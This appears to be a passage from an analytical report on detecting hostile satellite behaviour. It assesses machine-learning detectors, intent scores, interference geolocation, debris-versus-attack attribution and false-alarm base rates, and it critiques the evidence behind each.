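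Kwon and Yoon tested PairWatch on a benchmark of 359 windows. Eleven are real approaches by Russian inspector satellites between 2017 and 2020, including the pair Cosmos 2542 and 2543, and another 100 are simulated hostile approaches. The remaining 248 are harmless and include routine station-keeping, neighbouring Starlink satellites, scientific satellites that share an orbit, and the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, which fly in close formation. The test set contains all eleven real approaches, 55 simulated approaches and 120 harmless windows.

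On the real cases, a standard single-satellite detector did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.228. It ranked a real approach below a harmless window more than three times in four. A simple rule that looks for large swings in closing speed also did worse than guessing, at 0.380, because an inspector matches its target's orbit and so produces unusually small swings. PairWatch reached 0.874.

That figure averages two very different results. Kwon and Yoon also report how well PairWatch and three other neural networks separate the eleven real approaches from each kind of harmless window:

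| Harmless windows | LSTM-AD | TranAD | Anomaly Transformer | PairWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other satellites on related orbits | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Routine station-keeping | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Starlink neighbours | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| TanDEM-X formation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The first three rows cover 82 of the 120 harmless test windows, and the formation accounts for the other 38. PairWatch scores a perfect 1.00 on the 82 and 0.60 on the 38, which is close to guessing. The weighted average is 0.87.

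TranAD scored 0.861 on the real cases and the unmodified Anomaly Transformer 0.848, but with only eleven cases, PairWatch's advantage over them is not statistically significant. Kwon and Yoon instead base their claim on PairWatch being the only network for which one threshold puts every real approach above every harmless window outside the formation, by a margin of 0.010.

They also report that this held in all 1,000 random resamples of the test windows, which they take as evidence that the result is not an accident of a small sample. But this outcome was guaranteed, because if the lowest real score in a sample is above the highest harmless score, the same is true of any set of windows drawn from it. Testing whether the margin holds beyond this sample requires data from new close approaches.

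### Harmless pairs that look hostile

TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X are German satellites that image the same ground from slightly different positions so that their operators can calculate the ground's elevation. They fly in a helix formation, typically about 2 km apart but sometimes as close as 120 metres, which is closer than most of the Russian approaches in the benchmark. During each orbit they move together and apart in a regular, symmetrical pattern, as does an inspector satellite circling its target.

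PairWatch looks for this symmetry, which explains both its perfect scores elsewhere and its failure here. Kwon and Yoon think more training would not help, because at the resolution of TLEs the formation differs from an inspection only in its purpose. An operator can put the German pair on a list of known formations because its owners have explained what it does, but a secret formation would not be on that list.

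Kwon and Yoon then ran the trained network on a Chinese case from January 2022, when Shijian-21 came within about 0.9 km of BeiDou-2 G2, a dead Chinese navigation satellite that it later towed out of GEO. The approach scored higher than 89 per cent of the test windows, the median of the eleven Russian cases, and every harmless window outside the formation. They treat this single event as evidence that a detector developed around Russian satellites in LEO also works on a Chinese one in GEO.

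Kwon and Yoon define an adversary as someone who approaches a satellite they do not own. China owned both satellites, so by that definition this result is closer to a false alarm. The score would also be the same whether China meant to clear debris or to show that it can drag satellites away.

The objection may also apply to the benchmark. Kwon and Yoon describe the eleven real cases as episodes between Russian inspector satellites. If both satellites in some of these pairs were Russian, those cases also fall outside the definition, and PairWatch has learned to recognise skilled close flying more than hostility.

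### Measuring the opportunity to attack

He, Brown and colleagues use no training data in *Detecting Satellite Maneuver Intent Using Game Theory*, a paper from the 2025 AMOS space surveillance conference. They calculate how soon one satellite could hit another by solving Lambert's problem, which means finding the path that links two points in a given time. For each moment in the coming day, they look for collision paths that need a single burn of no more than 500 m/s and keep the shortest flight time.

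Whenever a new TLE arrives, they do this once from the satellite's old orbit and once from its new one. If the two shortest times are T₁ and T₂, the score is:

Intent = T₁ / (T₁ + T₂)

A score of 0.5 means that nothing has changed. A score near 1 means that the satellite has moved to where it could strike much sooner.

He and colleagues applied the score to three past approaches. HTV-1, a Japanese cargo craft, flew to the International Space Station in September 2009. Its last burns before arrival cut the shortest possible attack time from 22 minutes to one, for a score of 22/23, or 0.96. The score peaked at 0.91 for Cosmos 2542 and 2543, near the American reconnaissance satellite USA-245, and at 0.78 for China's Shijian-25, which approached Shijian-21 in June 2025.

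The highest score of the three therefore went to a supply ship that the station's crew was expecting. He and colleagues count HTV-1 as a success because the score rose after the published manoeuvres, and the method did detect the approach. But they describe scores near 1 as a sign of a hostile manoeuvre, although the formula measures only opportunity and any craft that docks must first come within minutes of a collision.

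Small changes can also shift the score a lot. Between two of HTV-1's burns, when no manoeuvre was published, the shortest attack fell from two minutes to one, which is enough for a score of 0.67. In January 2020 the score for the Russian satellites rose from 0.67 to 0.91 in roughly two days, although they stayed about 370 km from USA-245 and public records listed no manoeuvre. He and colleagues suspect an unrecorded burn, though errors in the TLEs could have had the same effect.

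Other researchers train networks to classify intent directly. One such network, cited by He and colleagues, sorts relative orbits into eleven categories of malicious intent. People label the training data for these networks by deciding what a spying or attacking orbit should look like, so at best the networks reproduce their judgement. Researchers cannot check whether that judgement is right, because there is no public collection of approaches whose operators have confirmed a hostile purpose.

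The more useful part of the AMOS paper is a thought experiment about two satellites: Red, which may attack, and Blue, which must raise the alarm. Red has no plan to attack until an order arrives from the ground, and Blue never learns when that happens. Red does best if it behaves the same way before and after the order. It can also make threatening moves early on, so that Blue wastes fuel and attention on false alarms. If Red does this well, its motion contains almost no information about whether the order has come. Better sensors would not help Blue, because the change is a decision made on the ground.

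### What the orbit of Cosmos 2612 shows

Cosmos 2612's approach to ICEYE-X36 in October 2026 shows how much analysts can establish from motion. Buitrago Montenegro projected both satellites' orbits forward from several days before the closest approach and found that, without any burns, they would have been about 340 km apart on 18 October. He then removed the burns of one satellite at a time. Without Cosmos 2612's burns, the projection missed the observed position by at least 29 times the expected error in every test that went back two days or more. Without ICEYE-X36's apparent burns, it never missed by more than 1.2 times that error.

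He reports that he changed part of his test for deciding which satellite was responsible after seeing the first results, but the margins are so large that there is little doubt about the answer. The Russian satellite stayed within 5 km of its target for more than 41 hours, moving at under 0.1 m/s relative to it when they were closest, and then withdrew. Its preparations had begun in May, when it used 117 m/s of delta-v, about two-thirds of the total for the operation, to tilt its orbit to match the target's.

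So Russia made the approach deliberately and used a lot of fuel to do it. The orbits do not show whether ICEYE agreed to it, because an invited approach would have looked the same. ICEYE-X36 held its course, but that does not settle the question either. Its operator may have accepted the approach or failed to notice it, or the satellite may have lacked the fuel to move.

### Agatha

Slingshot Aerospace, which sells tracking data, took a different approach with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its system, Agatha, searches large constellations for satellites that behave slightly differently from the rest. Axios' *New AI system hunts for satellites behaving oddly in space* gives two examples of what it can detect. A satellite that is heavier than the others manoeuvres differently and may carry another payload, and a spy satellite may communicate with only a few ground stations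 in its home country and allied states.

Agatha uses inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer sets a goal and the software learns by trial and error how to reach it. The inverse method infers from observed behaviour the goal or strategy that would explain it. This goal or strategy is closer to intent than an anomaly score is, but several goals can usually explain the same behaviour, and the method has no sure way to choose between them.

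Real constellations are too new to supply enough examples, so Slingshot simulated 60 years of constellation data, planted bad actors in it and trained its Agatha system on the result. Slingshot then ran Agatha on real satellites, and the operators confirmed innocent explanations for the ones it flagged, which were changing missions or malfunctioning. The test included no known hostile satellite, so it could not show that Agatha can recognise one.

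A detector trained on invented adversaries may learn to recognise the simulator that produced them. In the PairWatch benchmark, LSTM-AD had the highest overall AUROC of all the detectors, 0.957, but the lowest of the four neural networks on the real approaches. Kwon and Yoon attribute its lead to one comparison, between simulated approaches and formation flying, and conclude that it had learned to recognise the simulator. Agatha may not have this fault, but a test on harmless satellites would not show whether it does.

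### What context can add

Analysts consider a satellite's motion along with who owns it, what it has done before, what it communicates with and what is happening on the ground. When hostile and harmless approaches produce the same motion, the motion does not change the probability that an approach is hostile, so the judgment depends entirely on the other information.

Ownership is the easiest thing to check, and checking it prevents many errors. It would have shown an analyst that Shijian-21, Shijian-25 and Resurs-P3 were each approaching a satellite of their own country. But public sources can be wrong about ownership. *Checkmate?*, a commentary published by the London defence think tank RUSI after the May manoeuvres, says that ICEYE-X36 does not belong to an American entity, while Buitrago Montenegro names ICEYE's American arm as the owner. RUSI also identifies ICEYE-X36 as the satellite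 whose services Ukrainians paid for with donations in 2022, but it was launched in March 2024.

A satellite's history, or its country's, is harder to use fairly. RAND's *How Russia Is Intercepting Communications from European Satellites* (2026) describes two Russian satellites that have shadowed European ones for years, and in 2018 the French defence minister accused Russia of espionage after one of them came near a Franco-Italian military satellite. That record makes it reasonable to suspect the next Russian satellite that approaches, but suspicion can also begin before anything has happened. In May 2025 Russia launched Cosmos 2588 into the same orbital plane as an American satellite that experts believe takes reconnaissance pictures. In a statement quoted in Breaking Defense's *Russia's new Cosmos satellite orbiting near US sat piques ASAT fears* (2025), US Space Command went straight from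 the launch to Russia's counterspace weapons. A model that knew each satellite's nationality could learn the same suspicion from the PairWatch benchmark, because all eleven of its real approaches are Russian.

Radio links can help show whether the target's operator consented to an approach. *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) explains that in a cooperative approach the target shares navigation measurements with the visitor, while in a non-cooperative one the visitor relies on its own sensors. The absence of a link is weaker evidence, since a dead satellite such as BeiDou-2 G2 cannot share measurements even when the visit is friendly. The quickest check is to ask the target's operator. Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* calls the October approach nonconsensual, and Iceye, which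 supplies Ukraine's forces, is very unlikely to have invited a Russian military satellite.

In this case, context rules out servicing and makes some unfriendly purpose close to certain, but it does not establish which one. RUSI considered intimidation, interference with the satellite's data, and physical destruction. It judged interference or interception most likely, partly because Russia would hardly use so much fuel on a threat alone. After the October approach, a commentator quoted in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft* (Wall, 2026) thought it was mostly a matter of "demonstrating military prowess". These are well-informed readings of an unusually well-documented case, yet they would call for different responses.

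Software may soon gather the context as well. Lt. Col. Ashton Harvey of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, said at an industry conference that language models could search foreign news and social media for signs that a satellite deserves attention. Analysts weigh the results, but Harvey said people tend to dismiss an AI's unexpected findings as mistakes. Another speaker, Pat Biltgen of the contractor Booz Allen, said one obvious error can destroy their trust in a system that is nearly always right.

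News reports also repeat one another. The Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), ran the October story under a headline saying that ICEYE-X36 spies for Ukraine. It took its account from a military news channel, which cited independent satellite trackers, and the article warns that errors in public orbital data make the distance uncertain. A model that treated the article as new evidence of a close approach would count the same TLEs twice.

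## How the cause of lost signals and failed satellites is found

A close approach gives analysts a suspect, but when a signal breaks up or a satellite goes silent, there may be no other spacecraft nearby. Operators then have to establish what happened before anyone can ask who did it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Simple to Nefarious* reports a speech in which Gen. Kevin Chilton, then head of Air Force Space Command, listed possible causes: faulty software, a broken wire, a burned-out amplifier, jamming by one's own side, weather on Earth or in space, debris, and "nefarious operations", the only one of these that is an attack.

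### How operators notice interference

A receiver can read a signal only if the signal is strong enough relative to everything else in the same band. Engineers measure this by dividing the signal's power by the sum of the interfering power and the receiver's own noise. By Shannon's formula, a link can carry at most log₂(1 + ratio) bits per second per hertz of bandwidth. If the signal is ten times as strong as the noise and there is no interference, the limit is about 3.5 bits. If a jammer then adds interference as strong as the signal, the ratio drops from 10 to 10/(10 + 1), or 0.91, and the limit falls to 0.93 bits, a little over a quarter of what it was.

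A dying transmitter lowers the ratio too, so the receiver also has to measure the total power in the band. Jamming raises it, while a failed amplifier or a misaligned antenna lowers it. Many receivers have an automatic gain control, a circuit that reduces amplification as incoming power increases, so its setting shows the rise. Spoofing is harder to detect because the false signal imitates the real one. The receiver has to check for contradictions, such as a sudden jump in its calculated position.

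Operators also compare reports from different places. A jammer near a satellite's users affects only the receivers within its range. A jammer aimed at a communications satellite's uplink can affect everyone the satellite serves, because the satellite usually amplifies the interference and sends it back down. The US government's GPS page *Spectrum & Interference Issues* lists space weather beside jamming as a cause of lost signals. Space weather tends to affect a whole region, and a solar radio burst affects the entire sunlit side of the Earth. Even so, in 1967 US officers at first mistook the effects of a solar storm for Soviet jamming.

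Armed forces and companies run networks to make these comparisons. SatNews' *The Defenders Critical Satellite Communications* (2017) describes a US Air Force squadron that identifies, characterises and locates interference with military and commercial satellites. The Aerospace Corporation has proposed using the receivers already on commercial satellites as extra sensors. Kratos, which sells monitoring, reports sustained interference from Iran against at least six commercial satellites in GEO. Some of it overpowered the authorised users, some swept or pulsed, and some followed authorised traffic when that traffic changed. The last pattern is the best evidence of intent, since a badly pointed antenna would not follow changes in another user's traffic.

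### What classifiers can sort

An image-recognition network can learn to classify interference from spectrograms, which show a received signal's power at each frequency over time. A sweeping jammer, for instance, appears as slanted lines. Boumeftah and Karabulut Kurt (2025), in *Leveraging Orbital Dynamics with RF Signal Features*, cite work that used this method to distinguish jamming from spoofing even when signals were weak. They add that the usual test data come from ground trials with navigation receivers, which do not reproduce conditions in orbit.

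Their own classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), looks for interference from another satellite. They simulated 3,600 encounters, each 144 minutes long, between a communications satellite in GEO and a second satellite in LEO, medium orbit or GEO. The second satellite was benign in a third of the encounters, covert in a third (shadowing the target and occasionally jamming), and openly threatening in a third.

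Guessing would be right a third of the time. The forest was right in 67.6 per cent of cases with radio measurements alone, 68.7 per cent with the satellites' relative motion alone, and 94.7 per cent with both. Most of the gain came in the covert class. With radio data alone, it identified only 47 per cent of covert cases, because brief jamming looks much like ordinary fluctuation. With both kinds of data it identified 96 per cent, though about one in nine of the cases it labelled covert were not.

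These figures come entirely from simulated signals and orbits, and the simulator's rules created much of the difference between the classes. Benign satellites interfered about 6 per cent of the time, covert ones 20 per cent and threatening ones 77 per cent, and each class had its own typical manoeuvres. The model may have learned little more than those settings. The 94.7 per cent does not measure how well software can tell an attack from an accident, because none of the classes was a broken amplifier, a badly aimed ground antenna or a solar burst.

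Onboard software could also react when a satellite is out of contact with the ground. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025), in *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, suggest that it might detect jamming or spoofing by itself. But they warn that such systems can behave unpredictably, and that the fast processors they need do not yet tolerate radiation well enough to work reliably in space.

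### Locating the transmitter

Suppose somebody on the ground beams interference at a satellite in GEO. No antenna sends all its power in one direction, so a faint copy also reaches a neighbouring satellite, and both satellites relay what they receive. A monitoring station records the two copies and shifts one in time and frequency until it best matches the other. The size of these shifts shows where the transmitter is.

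The station knows its own distance from each satellite, so it can subtract the delay on the way down. The remaining time difference corresponds to how much farther the transmitter is from one satellite than from the other, at 300 metres per microsecond. All the places on Earth with the same difference lie on a curve, which runs roughly north–south when the satellites are side by side above the equator. Two satellites three degrees apart in GEO are separated by about 2,200 km. If the transmitter is roughly below them, moving it 1 km east changes the path difference by about 62 metres, or 0.2 microseconds. An error of one microsecond therefore misplaces the curve by about 5 km.

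The frequency difference supplies another curve. GEO satellites are never quite still, and their motion shifts the frequency of what they receive, an effect called the Doppler shift. Suppose one satellite is moving north 2 m/s faster than the other and the interference is at 14 GHz, a common uplink frequency. Moving the transmitter 1 km north then changes the frequency difference by only about 0.0026 Hz:

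14 × 10⁹ Hz × (2 m/s ÷ 3 × 10⁸ m/s) × (1 km ÷ 35,800 km)

If the station can measure the frequency difference to within 0.01 Hz, it can locate the transmitter to within about 4 km north or south. The transmitter is where the two curves cross.

Measuring a frequency to 0.01 Hz takes roughly 100 seconds of signal, so short bursts are harder to locate. A signal with very little bandwidth gives a poor time difference. Errors in the satellites' estimated orbits matter even more. If the station's estimate of one satellite's speed towards the transmitter is wrong by a millimetre per second, the frequency shifts by 0.047 Hz and the curve moves by about 18 km. Operators remove most of this error by measuring a transmitter at a known position through the same two satellites at the same time and subtracting the discrepancy.

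Finding where interference comes from is not enough to explain it. In early 2026 France complained to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, about interference with its satellite Eutelsat 70B. ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record that France traced the source to Iraq and decoded the signal, which was carrying data. Pirates had been looking for gaps in the satellite's traffic and sending their own transmissions through them, which disturbed the paying users on either side. Without the decoded signal, the disruption and its source in Iraq would have fitted jamming equally well.

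### How much interference is accidental

Commercial operators have published a few figures. According to Advanced Television's *10% of all sat-interference is deliberate* (2012), the satellite operator Eutelsat attributed about 58 per cent of interference to accidents and human error, 6 per cent to intentional interference and 4 per cent to pirates. The 10 per cent in the headline includes the pirates, although they want to use a satellite rather than silence it. Route Fifty's *More satellites means more SATCOM gridlock* (2012) quotes a speaker who put deliberate jamming at about 5 per cent and blamed most of the rest on misaligned antennas and transmitters. Both articles cover conference talks in Washington in the same month, so the figures may come from one source.

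The best-known military figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the general who gave it could only guess how many cases of jamming an adversary had caused. Breaking Defense's *US Jammed Own Satellites 261 Times; What If Enemy Did?* (2015) reports a speech by Gen. John Hyten, then head of Air Force Space Command. He said that jamming had kept his command from getting information down from its satellites 261 times so far that year, about 23 times a month. He then asked how many of those cases an adversary had caused and answered, "I really don't know. My guess is zero." Afterwards he told reporters that the cause was "almost always self-jamming", meaning that American radars or radios had interfered by mistake.

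The figure of 261 is a count of interference incidents, but the share that was self-inflicted is General Hyten's guess. The headline leaves out his uncertainty. CSIS's *Satellite Jamming* goes further and reports as fact that US forces were unintentionally jamming satellite communications 23 times a month. Hyten also said that the military did not know enough about its own transmissions, let alone an adversary's, which is a good reason not to treat his guess as a measurement.

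Other officers agree with him on the general point. Lt. Gen. Chance Saltzman, then the Space Force's operations chief, said that "a lot of RF interference is unintentional" and that users often do not know their signals leak into other bands, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Interference with Space Maneuver and Communications of Concern, Space Force Official Says* (2021). U.S. Air Forces Central says that operators can easily find and fix the most common accidental causes. Friendly forces also cause some interference deliberately. An Air Force Reserve Command unit spends 200 days a year training American forces to cope with jamming and warns aviation and shipping a few weeks before each exercise.

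None of these statements includes a systematic count of causes, and the percentages date from 2012, before the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East spread jamming across large regions. ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 98th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025) reports that by March 2025 the head of ITU's radio bureau cited a "persistent and increasing number" of reported cases of interference with satellite navigation. The accidental share is probably lower now, at least for navigation signals near war zones.

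### When a satellite fails

A satellite still works after interference stops, but a failed one may never transmit again, and a silent satellite gives its operator no data about what happened. *Space Debris and Nuclear Strategic Stability* (Dalal, Boley and Byers, 2024) examined whether a government could mistake a debris strike on a nuclear early-warning or communications satellite in GEO for an attack.

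Dalal and colleagues begin their case with how little of the debris in GEO can be seen. The US network tracks roughly 1,000 objects there, down to about a metre across, but around 33,000 objects larger than 1 cm are thought to cross the region. They cite a 2018 study led by Daniel Oltrogge, which estimated that debris over 1 cm hits a satellite in GEO about once every four years and debris over 20 cm about once every fifty. They think the rate is now higher, because break-ups between 2019 and 2021 added more than a thousand fragments.

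That estimate covers the whole population of satellites. If about 600 working satellites share GEO and run equal risks, the six main American early-warning satellites, whose loss could start a nuclear crisis, would together suffer such a strike about once in 400 years. They would be hit somewhat more often than that because they are large.

Most strikes would also leave no visible wreckage. In NASA's standard model, a collision shatters a satellite only if the projectile's energy exceeds 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. Shattering a 1,000 kg satellite therefore takes more than 40 million joules, the energy of a 5 kg projectile at 4 km/s, which is about the highest collision speed in GEO. A solid aluminium ball of that mass is about 15 cm across. A smaller projectile leaves a crater and may destroy an antenna or a power line, but the satellite stays in one piece. Even a strike near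 the threshold would be hard to see. When researchers fired 40-gram aluminium balls at small model satellites in a laboratory, the satellites broke into 1,000 to 1,800 fragments, all under about 20 cm. In GEO, the US network would not track the projectile or the pieces.

Meteoroids, small natural particles from comets and asteroids, outnumber debris at that height. Dalal and colleagues report that meteoroids pierce millimetre-thick aluminium about 1.5 times a year per square metre. Few of those holes can be serious, because a satellite with ten square metres exposed would collect about fifteen a year, and many GEO satellites work for fifteen years or longer. But the occasional particle that hits a vital part would leave nothing visible from Earth.

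The cause of a satellite failure can remain uncertain long afterward. Olympus, an ESA communications satellite, lost control of its orientation and began to spin on 11 August 1993, at the peak of the Perseid meteor shower. Investigators later called a meteoroid strike the "probable" cause but never proved it. In 2017 Indonesia's Telkom-1 failed with what its operator called an antenna anomaly. Telescopes then showed it tumbling in a cloud of debris, but nobody found evidence that anything had hit it.

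Three other GEO satellites failed that summer. AMC-9 and NSS-806 lost many of their transponders, the units that relay signals, and EchoStar-3 stopped communicating and began to tumble. Dalal and colleagues think it quite possible that small impacts caused these failures too. Four strikes by centimetre-sized debris in one summer would be surprising, though smaller particles hit more often. Age is at least as likely an explanation for three of the four failures, since Telkom-1, NSS-806 and EchoStar-3 had been in orbit for eighteen years or more.

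### Telling a strike from a cyberattack

Dalal and colleagues rule out most attacks as sources of confusion. Early-warning satellites would see the launch of a direct-ascent weapon, and past co-orbital weapons have been big enough to track. They argue that jamming or a directed-energy attack would follow a close approach. A cyberattack is the exception because it needs no launch or manoeuvre.

More kinds of attack could resemble an accident than the paper allows. Ground stations can jam satellites in GEO from tens of thousands of kilometres away, as several European operators have found, and a co-orbital weapon less than a metre across could go untracked. However, a monitoring network would have a fair chance of detecting a jammer.

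Dalal and colleagues suggest distinguishing a strike from a cyberattack by checking whether the satellite still points the right way. They assume that an impact would probably make it tumble, while an intruder who wanted to stop its mission might not interfere with its attitude control, the system that keeps it pointed. They consider the worst case, in which the satellite sends nothing, and discuss five kinds of observation that could reveal a tumble or another sign of impact.

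| Observation | What it could show | Difficulty in GEO |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Regular flicker from a tumbling satellite | Needs darkness, and time to collect and process |
| Laser ranging | A weaker return as the satellite's reflector turns away | The satellite must already carry a reflector |
| Radar imaging | The satellite's orientation, day or night | Echoes are very weak at this distance |
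| Orbit measurement | A small displacement from the impact | Smaller than the usual error in the orbit |
| Visit by an inspector satellite | Possibly the crater itself | Takes much time and fuel, and a crater may look like a shadow or chipped paint |

The rule for small burns can be used to estimate how far a particle strike shifts a satellite's orbital position. Dalal and colleagues consider a 3-gram particle that hits a 1,000 kg satellite at 0.5 km/s along its path and changes its speed by 0.15 cm/s. This shifts the satellite by 385 metres over a day, less than the uncertainty of about a kilometre in the US network's predictions. They also give a shift of 16 metres for the first hour, but this applies the daily rate to a small part of one revolution. The real figure is nearer 5 metres, so the shift is even harder to detect early on. A faster strike would be easier to detect, since the same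 particle at 4 km/s would shift the satellite by about 3 km in a day.

Tumbling is also weaker evidence than the proposal implies. An intruder who controls a satellite can make it tumble, and so can a stuck thruster, while a particle that destroys only the antenna may leave the satellite pointing normally. Finding that a satellite is tumbling would therefore make an impact or a mechanical fault more likely, but would not rule out an attack.

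In LEO, Dalal and colleagues think confusion is unlikely, despite far more debris. The network tracks objects there down to about 5 cm, and radar works much better because echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance. An echo from 36,000 km is roughly 1.7 million times weaker than one from 1,000 km. Dalal and colleagues add that average collision speeds of 10 km/s make a visible breakup more likely. For a 1,000 kg satellite, that holds only for projectiles above about 8 cm. Debris between 1 and 5 cm is too small to track and too light to shatter such a satellite, so finding the cause in LEO also depends on quick follow-up.

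Dalal and colleagues conclude that investigators could usually find the cause if they had enough time and equipment. ESA has attributed past break-ups to collisions without seeing the projectile, but this took much longer than a crisis would allow. Because the United States has kept open the option of responding to attacks on NC3 with nuclear weapons, Dalal and colleagues want governments to presume that a lost satellite failed for harmless reasons until someone shows otherwise. They add that the risk of debris hitting a country's own satellites may discourage it from testing destructive weapons, though not from developing cyber or electronic ones.

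Machine learning could help mostly before contact is lost. Satellites send down telemetry, such as temperatures and voltages, and Bratu and Azcárate Ortega note that models can spot anomalies in it and predict component failures. A battery that has weakened for weeks points to wear, while a sudden jolt followed by a loss of power points to an impact. In a cyberattack, the telemetry may mislead because an intruder in the control system could alter it. Developers also lack examples to train models on. Even the cause of Olympus's failure is only probable, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a cyberattack that destroyed a satellite.

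### Naming a responsible state

Investigators might find from technical evidence that a transmitter at a certain place disrupted a satellite. To blame a state, they also have to show who ran the transmitter, on whose orders and for what purpose. ITU's Radio Regulations Board, which hears complaints about interference, has dealt with several cases in which governments established some of these facts but not all.

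In July 2024 Space Intel Report wrote that France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden had complained about interference with satellites, which the operators Eutelsat and SES said came from Russia. Sixteen months later, after talks between the governments, ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 100th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025) recorded that the interference to French and Swedish satellites came from Russian military installations. Russia would not describe the stations because they were military, but it offered to reduce their effect. This established who was transmitting, but not whether Russia meant to disrupt those satellites or was jamming something else and accepted the side effects. By March 2026 France and Luxembourg reported no further interference, while Sweden's Astra 4A satellite was still affected.

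Russia made a similar complaint. Citing its own monitoring stations, it told the board that somebody had been deliberately disrupting three of its Yamal satellites from Ukrainian territory since March 2022. Ukraine replied that the reports were mostly out of date and too vague to identify the affected frequencies. The board asked Russia to check whether the interference persisted and to send up-to-date reports, and asked Ukraine to investigate and act if the interference continued. In March 2026 Russia reported that the interference was continuing. Ukraine had not replied, and ITU officials thought a reply unlikely while the two countries were at war.

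Two states can also measure the same band and reach opposite conclusions. Britain says its data show that interference with BBC shortwave broadcasts comes from China. China's monitoring stations took bearings on the signals they heard and traced them to BBC transmitters in Madagascar and Oman. A board member pointed out that the two countries had not measured at the same times, so intermittent interference could explain both results. ITU can organise a joint campaign in which at least three stations listen at the same time for three weeks, and one in 2021 identified interference on about 70 per cent of the frequencies it monitored. Ground broadcasts like these are easier to monitor than a satellite uplink in a narrow beam.

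Interference that comes from a state's territory is not necessarily the state's doing. Iraq never answered France's letters about piracy on the satellite Eutelsat 70B, but the piracy stopped after Iraqi authorities acted. A state can also acknowledge jamming and defend it. After Jordan and Egypt complained, Israel promised to interfere with satellite navigation only against an imminent, verifiable threat and for no more than 15 minutes at a time, and the complaints stopped.

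Diplomats use "safety" for accidental hazards and "security" for deliberate threats, but Bratu and Azcárate Ortega point out that some languages have only one word for both. A government that reports a "security" incident in one of those languages may mean a collision with debris rather than an attack.

Machine learning can contribute to these disputes by matching signals. If new interference has the same modulation, timing and location as transmissions that a state has already acknowledged, the match is evidence against that state. But there are few acknowledged cases to match against. In the disputes above, only Russia and Israel acknowledged that their own forces had made the transmissions, and Russia did not say what its stations were for.

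## How often an alarm would be wrong

Analysts rarely become certain about a close approach or a burst of interference, so a warning usually reaches a commander as a probability. That probability depends on three numbers. The detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f are the shares of hostile and of harmless events that the software flags. The base rate b is the share of hostile events among all those it examines. Bayes' rule combines them:

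chance that an alarm is real = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of hostile events and 1 per cent of harmless ones, and one event in 10,000 is hostile. Out of a million events, 100 are hostile, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 1 per cent, are real. Catching all 100 hostile events would barely change that share. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would increase it to about 49 per cent, because the detector would then produce about 100 false alarms alongside the 95 real ones.

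With detection still at 95 per cent, the chance that an alarm is real is:

| Base rate | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% |

In a crisis, a commander may start to assume that one approach in 100 is hostile instead of one in 10,000. The chance that an alarm from the same detector is real then rises from 1 per cent to 49 per cent, although no sensor has recorded anything new. The higher base rate may be justified, since a state on the brink of war has more reason to attack satellites. But the increase comes entirely from the commander's view of the adversary, and someone briefed only on the final figure would not know that.

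A false alarm could also raise the true base rate. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Space* (Hayden, Reinhardt et al., 2020), a set of slides from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, sketches a model in which false positives add to the events that a state considers hostile. The state's response may then increase the other side's hostile intent. The slides give no results, so this is still a hypothesis.

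Repeated alarms can be weak evidence because a detector tends to repeat its mistakes. Two independent alarms from the 1 per cent detector would raise a one in 10,000 chance to about 47 per cent, but repeated alarms are often not independent, since whatever caused the first false alarm may still be there. Orbital Radar's *Close conjunction of Intelsat 1002 and MEV-2*, an automated alert, predicted that two GEO satellites would come within 0.00 km of each other on 15 June 2026 and rated the event high-severity. The two had been docked since 2021, when MEV-2, a servicing craft, attached itself to Intelsat 1002. FOD News' *Northrop Grumman Satellite Servicing Vehicle MEV-2 Passes 0.00 km From Intelsat 1002* explains that the catalogue keeps separate entries for them because MEV-2 will later move on to another client. Software that compares catalogue entries could raise this alarm every day without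 adding any evidence to the first alarm.

### How many harmless events there are

SpaceX moves its Starlink satellites whenever the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres to the US communications regulator for December 2025 to May 2026, about 1,140 a day. A detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate that examined all of them would raise about 2,070 false alarms, or eleven a day. A detector with a 0.01 per cent rate would raise about 21 over the six months. If one of these manoeuvres were hostile, fewer than one in twenty of the second detector's alarms would be real.

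Some of these manoeuvres could worry another government. Five of the ten objects that SpaceX says its satellites avoided most often are Chinese, and those five account for 7,037 manoeuvres, about 39 a day. SpaceX's satellites avoided one of them, Yaogan-36 04C, 1,057 times. Western analysts generally regard the Yaogan series as military reconnaissance satellites. A Chinese analyst would therefore see satellites of a company that also works for the US military change course near a Chinese military satellite about six times a day.

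In *Starlink Constellation*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) used public data to compare each Starlink satellite's daily change in height, position along the orbit and orbital plane with the median change in its shell, a group of satellites at the same height and tilt. They counted a movement when the difference exceeded five standard deviations. In five shells with about 5,950 satellites, they found 45,945 movements in 174 days, or 264 a day. They labelled 74.6 per cent as collision avoidance because a published prediction of a close approach fell within a day of the movement. Another 1.1 per cent came from newly arrived satellites. The data they used did not explain the remaining 24.3 per cent, about 64 movements a day.

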